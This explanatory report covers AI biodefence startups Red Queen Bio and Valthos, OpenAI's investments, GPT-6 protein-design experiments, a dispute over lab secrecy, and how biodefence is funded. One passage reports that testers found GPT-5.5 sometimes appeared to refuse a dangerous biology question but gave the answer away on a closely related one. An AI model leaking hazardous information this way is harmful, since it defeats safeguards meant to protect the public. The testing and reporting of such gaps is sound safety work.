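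By September 2026, Red Queen Bio had raised a total of $36 million and was working on antibodies against bird flu and other influenza viruses, according to *OpenAI-backed Red Queen Bio designs antibodies with AI* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal article. The company planned its first clinical trials for 2027. After influenza, it wants to work on coronaviruses, Ebola-like viruses and relatives of smallpox. Constantin names only the original investors, so it is unclear who supplied the $21 million that followed the seed round. OpenAI may have invested more, or other investors may have reduced the company's dependence on OpenAI.

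Red Queen Bio looks for antibodies that bind very tightly. "The tighter they bind, the less of them you need," Eroshenko told the Journal. Smaller doses matter because antibodies are expensive to make in large quantities. A factory that produced 100 kilograms of an antibody a year could supply 200,000 people at half a gram each, or two million if a better antibody worked at a tenth of the dose. But tight binding doesn't guarantee that a smaller dose will work. The antibody also has to attach somewhere that stops the virus, remain in the body long enough and keep working as the virus mutates, which influenza does constantly.

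Influenza is a reasonable first choice, since drug makers and regulators know it well and a good antibody would be useful even without a biological attack. But choosing influenza also means Red Queen Bio faces ordinary commercial competition. RQ Bio's June round alone was more than three times what Red Queen Bio has raised. Red Queen Bio's $36 million may pay for small first trials, which mainly check safety, but probably not for the large trials needed to show that an antibody prevents disease.

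### A test of the thesis with GPT-6

Red Queen Bio's plan depends on general-purpose models becoming good at designing proteins. The best public evidence on this comes from an experiment by OpenAI and a different partner, the protein company Onava. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, reports that OpenAI's models designed proteins by reasoning and writing ordinary code, and that for each of five targets, some of the designs bound in the laboratory.

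The first experiment asked for small new proteins that would stick to a chosen target. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, then specialised biology models supplied the amino-acid sequences (the chains of building blocks that fold into those shapes) and helped choose which designs to test. A second experiment started from existing antibodies and gave parts of them new sequences. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), gives these results:

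| Task | Designs tested | Designs that bound | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 | 10.9% |
| New binding loops for six nanobodies (very small antibodies) | 182 | 128 | 70% |
| Redesigned fragments of five therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 179 | 66% |

A success rate of about 11% is useful when a laboratory can test hundreds of designs, but results varied widely between targets. Of the 35 successes, 18 were against one target and only one was against the hardest, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary. The antibody results, which are closer to Red Queen Bio's work, look much better partly because the model began with antibodies that already bound.

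These results support the claim that defence can build on general models, but they don't show that it has to. RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, had a 19% success rate in its original paper. That figure comes from a separate experiment, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a defender could do at least as well without a frontier chatbot. OpenAI also needed specialised tools for part of the job.

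The trend is more favourable to Rajaniemi. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on a computer-based test of designing proteins around a required structure. A newer internal OpenAI model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. If laboratory tests confirm that lead, improvements in general models will soon reach protein designers more or less automatically, as co-scaling requires. But OpenAI has not released its strongest model, so a company like Red Queen Bio would benefit only if OpenAI gave it access.

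All five targets in the first experiment were human proteins, as Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, so the results provide little evidence of how well the model would do against a virus that changes to escape antibodies. A design that binds its target must also pass tests of stability, biological effect and safety before it can become a medicine.

### The dispute over secrecy and dangerous research

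Two days after the launch, Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, warned on X that Red Queen Bio might have automated equipment that could make viruses, and that OpenAI or its models might have access to it. The post got almost half a million views. Samin asked the company whether it had such equipment, whether it would make viruses or design new ones, and whether OpenAI's models could control any of this. He also worried that the company might be doing gain-of-function research.

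Rajaniemi called the post inaccurate. He said the company ran its AI experiments in "safe model systems", meaning harmless stand-ins for dangerous organisms. Before starting, he said, the company had asked whether it could do the work without increasing risk, and the founders had decided that it could, within certain boundaries. He added that he too was very concerned about AI systems having direct control over automated laboratories. The company denied working on phages (viruses that infect bacteria), which Samin had mentioned. Rajaniemi did not directly answer the list of questions.

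People close to the company confirmed that its equipment could produce viruses, but said this was normal for a biology laboratory. That weakens Samin's case considerably, because owning common equipment is very poor evidence of intent to misuse it. When he repeated his concerns in online forums, some readers found Rajaniemi's replies reassuring and thought Samin was relying on rumour. Others objected that he had left out the company's defensive purpose, which he then added. One reader argued that the founders were being punished for taking the dangers of their own research seriously, since they would have attracted less criticism if they had stayed quiet. Samin accepted that risky research aimed at building protection could be justified, but only with great transparency and strong security.

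The company has since answered part of this more clearly. According to Constantin, it rules out any dangerous gain-of-function work and says it does not create dangerous pathogens or isolate them from samples. If true, this excludes the worst possibilities that Samin raised. But the company still decides what counts as "dangerous", and its answer doesn't cover designing viruses on a computer or which AI systems can operate the equipment.

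The last of these questions became more relevant a month after the dispute, when OpenAI published the robot experiment. In it, a language model translated written protocols, one of them from GPT-5, into a robot's movements. The work was harmless, but the setup resembled the AI control of laboratories that Rajaniemi had said worried him. Red Queen Bio has a good reason to keep some things secret, because a detailed map of AI-enabled threats would help an attacker. It could still let independent biosafety experts inspect its laboratory and its rules for AI access in confidence, then publish their conclusions without releasing the map.

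## How the two companies differ, and whether AI companies should fund outside defenders

Valthos and Red Queen Bio both expect AI to make biological attacks easier, but they work at different points in an outbreak.

| | Valthos | Red Queen Bio |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Spot threats early and speed up the response | Have medicines ready for threats that AI could make possible |
| Product | Software for analysts and drug designers | Antibodies |
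| Stage of an outbreak | Detection and the first design of a countermeasure | Prevention and treatment |
| Timing | Mostly after a threat appears | Mostly before a threat appears |
| Customers | Federal agencies, national laboratories and drug companies, none of them named | None announced; probably governments, perhaps also insurers or AI companies |
| Legal form | Corporation (Valthos Inc.) | Public benefit corporation |
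| Ties to OpenAI | Investment from the OpenAI Startup Fund | OpenAI led the seed round and ran a joint experiment |
| Public results | No performance figures | A 79-fold gain in DNA cloning with GPT-5; no antibody measurements |

The most important difference between the companies is timing. Red Queen Bio has to guess which viruses to prepare for, and if it guesses wrong, it could end up with an effective antibody against a virus that never spreads. Valthos doesn't have to guess, but people may already be ill by the time its software has a sequence to analyse.

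Both companies aim to design countermeasures, and they could help each other do so. If Valthos's software predicted that a new flu variant was about to become dominant, Red Queen Bio could test whether its antibody still attached to that variant and start redesigning the antibody if it didn't.

The two companies also leave the same gaps. Scharfman and Strahle divide biosecurity into four layers of defence: delay, detect, withstand and combat. Valthos works mainly on detection and Red Queen Bio on combating disease. Neither does much to delay an attacker or to help people withstand an outbreak while they wait for a medicine.

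### The case for funding outside defenders

OpenAI can decide who gets help from its own models, but someone ChatGPT refuses to help can try a rival's model, or download one and run it privately. A vaccine or a detection system works regardless of which model the attacker used. SecureBio made this argument in 2026 when it accepted a grant from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. It wrote that the world will soon need defences "that don't depend on any single company's safeguards".

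Jason Kwon gave Reuters a similar reason for the Red Queen Bio investment in November 2025. He said OpenAI wanted "to increase the overall resilience of the overall ecosystem" and called "more technology" one of the best ways to reduce risk. That answer suits a company that sells technology, though air filters and virus tests are technology too. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI should own part of the companies that build the defences.

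Most biological defences also work against natural outbreaks, so the case for funding them depends much less on how dangerous AI turns out to be, which is still uncertain after the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The OpenAI Foundation's biosecurity programme covers both natural and AI-enabled outbreaks. If AI models never help attackers much, OpenAI's spending on filtering biology questions will have achieved little, but better wastewater monitoring would still help a city catch its next flu outbreak sooner.

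Another argument is that, in fairness, those who create a risk should help pay to reduce it. Suppose that an AI model raised the yearly chance of a pandemic by one in 10,000, and that such a pandemic would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected harm would be $1 billion a year, and the developer would bear almost none of it. Economists call this an externality, and the usual remedy is to make whoever causes the cost pay for it.

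That is a strong argument for making AI companies pay, but it applies poorly to an investment. If Red Queen Bio does well, OpenAI will make a profit and so will have paid nothing for the risk. The argument also doesn't justify letting the company that causes a risk choose who defends against it. A tax or a liability law would fit the principle better, and would stop rival developers from benefiting without contributing. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues discuss liability for the biological risks of AI models in an appendix to their Harvard report. Until a government passes such a law, voluntary funding is probably better than none, provided it doesn't become a reason to delay the law.

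### Conflicts of interest

OpenAI owns part of Red Queen Bio, does research with it and sells models that may add to the risk Red Queen Bio addresses. If the startup found that a new OpenAI model was alarmingly good at designing viruses, publishing the finding would embarrass its lead investor. Valthos has less of a conflict of interest, since its software detects pathogens and does not assess AI models.

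Some of OpenAI's leaders also had personal stakes. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Nicole Seligman, a board member, had invested in HelixNano, so they were due to receive shares in Red Queen Bio when it became a separate company. Kwon had an indirect stake, held through the startup incubator Y Combinator, that OpenAI valued at less than $2,500. OpenAI told Reuters that none of the three took part in approving the investment, and that its chief compliance officer and board members without a conflict reviewed it. This is the right procedure, and Kwon's stake is trivial, but Seetharaman gives no value for Altman's or Seligman's.

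OpenAI is unlikely to exaggerate biological dangers to profit from Red Queen Bio, because the company's whole seed round was $15 million and OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the time. A more plausible worry is that OpenAI gets goodwill for little money. It could point to its investments when lawmakers ask for stricter rules, or feel less pressure to improve its own safeguards. The loss of pressure is probably small, because OpenAI would still face lawsuits and public anger if its model helped with an attack. The political benefit could be much larger, and would do harm if it let OpenAI avoid a more expensive measure that would have reduced the risk more.

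Red Queen Bio's answer to concerns about its independence from OpenAI is that it is a public benefit corporation and is open to working with other developers. Goodwin describes it as working with "frontier labs" in general. These are good signs but fairly weak protections. In Delaware, where most venture-backed US startups incorporate, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose, and they generally need at least 2% of the shares. If Red Queen Bio is incorporated there, OpenAI may be one of the few shareholders able to enforce its mission. A project with Anthropic or Google on the scale of the GPT-5 experiment would be better evidence of independence.

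SecureBio, which tests OpenAI's models, offers a more detailed example of how to handle the problem. The OpenAI Foundation's $17.2 million grant to SecureBio pays only for its detection work, which has separate leadership and a separate budget from the model testing. The grant places no limits on what anybody at SecureBio can publish. In April, while the grant was still pending, SecureBio's testers reported that GPT-5.5 sometimes appeared to refuse a dangerous question but then gave away the answer when responding to a closely related question. One critical report can't rule out that SecureBio's reports will gradually become kinder, particularly as OpenAI also pays it for some of its tests. But outsiders can at least check SecureBio's conduct against its published terms. Red Queen Bio could publish similar terms, including a right to report dangerous models without OpenAI's permission.

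### Who will pay for the defences

Governments are the main buyers of biological defences, and their budgets can change sharply. In the United States, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) pays companies to develop medical countermeasures. For 2026, the Trump administration proposed cutting BARDA's budget by $361 million, or about 36%. It also proposed cutting $150 million from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a military agency that might buy software like Valthos's.

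Congress rejected the BARDA cut and slightly increased the agency's budget. That was good news for the startups, but it doesn't make their planning much easier, because a company can lose BARDA as a customer even when the agency's overall budget survives. For example, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., withdrew $500 million from BARDA's work on mRNA vaccines.

The proposed cut implies that BARDA had a yearly budget of about $1 billion. The two startups' 2025 rounds came to $45 million, about 4.5% of that. Red Queen Bio has since raised another $21 million, which brings the total to about 6.6%. Investors can get companies like these started but can't replace a government that buys medicines for a whole population.

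A disaster could quickly expand the market for biodefence. Valthos models its approach to customers on Palantir, which built its government business after the attacks of 11 September 2001, while US spending on homeland security rose from $16 billion to $69 billion. Investors in biodefence may be betting on a similar surge after a biological attack. That is a reasonable bet for a venture fund, which needs only a few enormous successes, but it is a grim way to pay for public safety because most of the money would arrive after the attack.

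The money might also go to the wrong things. After the anthrax letter attacks of 2001, US biodefence spending rose from about $700 million that year to about $4 billion in 2002 and nearly $8 billion in 2005. Much of it went on anthrax. Emergent BioSolutions made the only approved anthrax vaccine and had one contract worth $911 million for 29.4 million doses, about $31 each. A congressional investigation in 2021 found that for a decade this vaccine had taken nearly half the budget of the national stockpile of emergency medicines. Its price had risen 800% since 1998.

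Preparing for a repeat of the last attack was understandable, but it left far less money for other threats. Valthos might do fairly well under such spending because it could adapt its software to whichever pathogen officials feared. Red Queen Bio would do extremely well if it already had an antibody against that pathogen, but badly if it had prepared for a different one.

Red Queen Bio hopes to depend less on governments by finding private payers. Rajaniemi expects AI investors to refuse to tolerate an unpriced risk on the scale of COVID-19. That seems optimistic. Investors readily accept risks that fall mostly on other people, and after a pandemic it would be very hard to prove which AI model, if any, had helped cause it. For the same reason, few AI developers would buy pandemic insurance unless a law required it.

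AI developers could also pay Red Queen Bio directly. This would help with demand but worsen the conflict of interest, because the company would rely on them for income as well as investment. Ordinary drug sales look like a better source of private money. If an antibody that prevented seasonal flu got through trials and beat its competitors, it could earn revenue every winter from hospitals and insurers, whether or not they were concerned about bioterrorism.

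### Attackers can choose a different threat

A natural virus spreads whether or not doctors have a treatment for it, but an attacker can find out which treatments exist and choose a virus they don't treat. If a government stockpiled antibodies against five of 20 equally likely virus families, it would be ready for a quarter of natural outbreaks but perhaps for none of the deliberate ones.

For this reason, some people working on biosecurity put broader defences first. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads the OpenAI Foundation's work on resilience. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he promises that the foundation will prioritise "pathogen-agnostic" defences, which work without anyone having to predict the threat. His examples include protective equipment and indoor air cleaning, though he also lists medical countermeasures. A well-fitting mask filters particles that carry a virus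 even if the virus is new.

Detection can be broad as well. SecureBio sequences all the genetic material it can find in wastewater and nasal swabs, without deciding in advance which pathogens to look for. A system that checked only for known threats could miss one engineered to look different. Detection also has to be quick. SecureBio needs 14 days to get from a sample to a result that officials can act on, and it plans to use its grant to cut this to three. If cases doubled every four days, the extra 11 days would mean nearly seven times as many infections by the time anyone raised the alarm.

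Red Queen Bio can reply that it plans to cover other virus families after influenza. An antibody that attaches to a part shared by a whole family could also work against strains that don't exist yet. Covering the most dangerous families would be useful even if attackers switched to other families, because it would push them towards viruses that are less deadly, spread less easily or are harder to make.

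The other reply is to develop countermeasures faster. An attacker can spend as long as they like on a weapon, but "we don't have years to design a countermeasure", Scharfman told the Wall Street Journal, according to Constantin. If Red Queen Bio could produce a good antibody within weeks of a new virus appearing, it would matter less which virus the attacker chose. Valthos's software could let it start earlier, but the antibody would still have to be tested in trials and manufactured.

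The possibility of switching is a good reason not to rely on medicines as the main defence, but they are still worth funding. Masks and clean air could slow almost any airborne disease from the first day, and medicines could treat the people who caught it anyway. The possibility of switching does suggest that a funder worried mainly about deliberate attacks should pay for broad defences like masks and clean air first.

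### Shares, grants, model access and public money

Equity funding lets a startup hire people before it has a product, and if the startup later finds customers, its work can continue without further donations. But venture investors look for companies that could grow very large, and stockpiling masks for an emergency that may never come doesn't offer that kind of growth. If AI companies supported defenders only by buying shares, they would neglect some of the defences that are hardest for an attacker to avoid.

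Grants are better suited to work that protects everybody but has no obvious customer. The OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio was larger than Red Queen Bio's whole seed round, and it gave the foundation no shares. SecureBio will speed up detection, extend its nasal-swab programme to three more cities, and pay outside consultants to look for ways to evade the system. It wants to show governments and donors what a national system would cost. A company hoping to sell that system would have less reason to share that information.

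Earlier grants were much smaller. OpenAI once divided $1 million among 14 organisations, including the Nuclear Threat Initiative, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons*. That is an average of about $71,000 each, though each could also get up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes more than $5 million for 11 projects, including a system at the California Institute of Technology for detecting biological threats. The forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A shared fund makes conflicts of interest less serious, because no recipient depends on a single developer for funding.

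The OpenAI Foundation could give on a much larger scale. When Zaremba wrote, it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, although these cover cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and young people as well as biology. It expects to eventually spend $25 billion on resilience and medical research combined.

Most of the foundation's wealth is a stake of roughly a quarter in OpenAI, so it can give more away as the company becomes more valuable. This arrangement already closely resembles the financial half of Red Queen Bio's defensive co-scaling. But if OpenAI's value collapsed while its rivals' models kept improving, the money for defence would shrink as the risk grew. The foundation and the company also have almost the same board, so the foundation is not an independent judge of what OpenAI owes the public.

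AI companies seem most willing to offer access to their models. OpenAI does this through Rosalind Biodefense and promised more access in its June 2026 action plan. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) and its sister company Isomorphic Labs announced a programme that uses their AI models to help prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. Access is valuable to defenders who need to analyse sequences or design proteins, and only the developer can provide it. It is also cheap for the developer, because credits cost less to supply than their list price, and it introduces new users to the developer's products.

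But model credits from an AI company, even $10 million worth, can't buy laboratory supplies. SecureBio's laboratory can process more than 80 wastewater and swab samples a week, but before the grant it was running well below that because of the cost of materials for its sequencing machines.

The UK government will contribute £100 million to a planned AI Biosecurity Lab, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). OpenAI will add £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. Google DeepMind will join research projects and may provide access to its models. Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that none of the companies' share is cash. The headline figure of £300 million therefore overstates what the lab can spend on staff and experiments.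 The government has not said how long its own £100 million must last. If spread over five years, it would come to £20 million a year.

Even so, this arrangement deals with several problems of private funding. The lab will be an independent non-profit, it will have models from more than one developer, and it can work on defences that no investor would back. It will also advise the UK's medicines regulator on how to assess medicines designed by AI. This advice could eventually help Red Queen Bio and Valthos more than another funding round, because both depend on regulators to let new medicines reach patients quickly.
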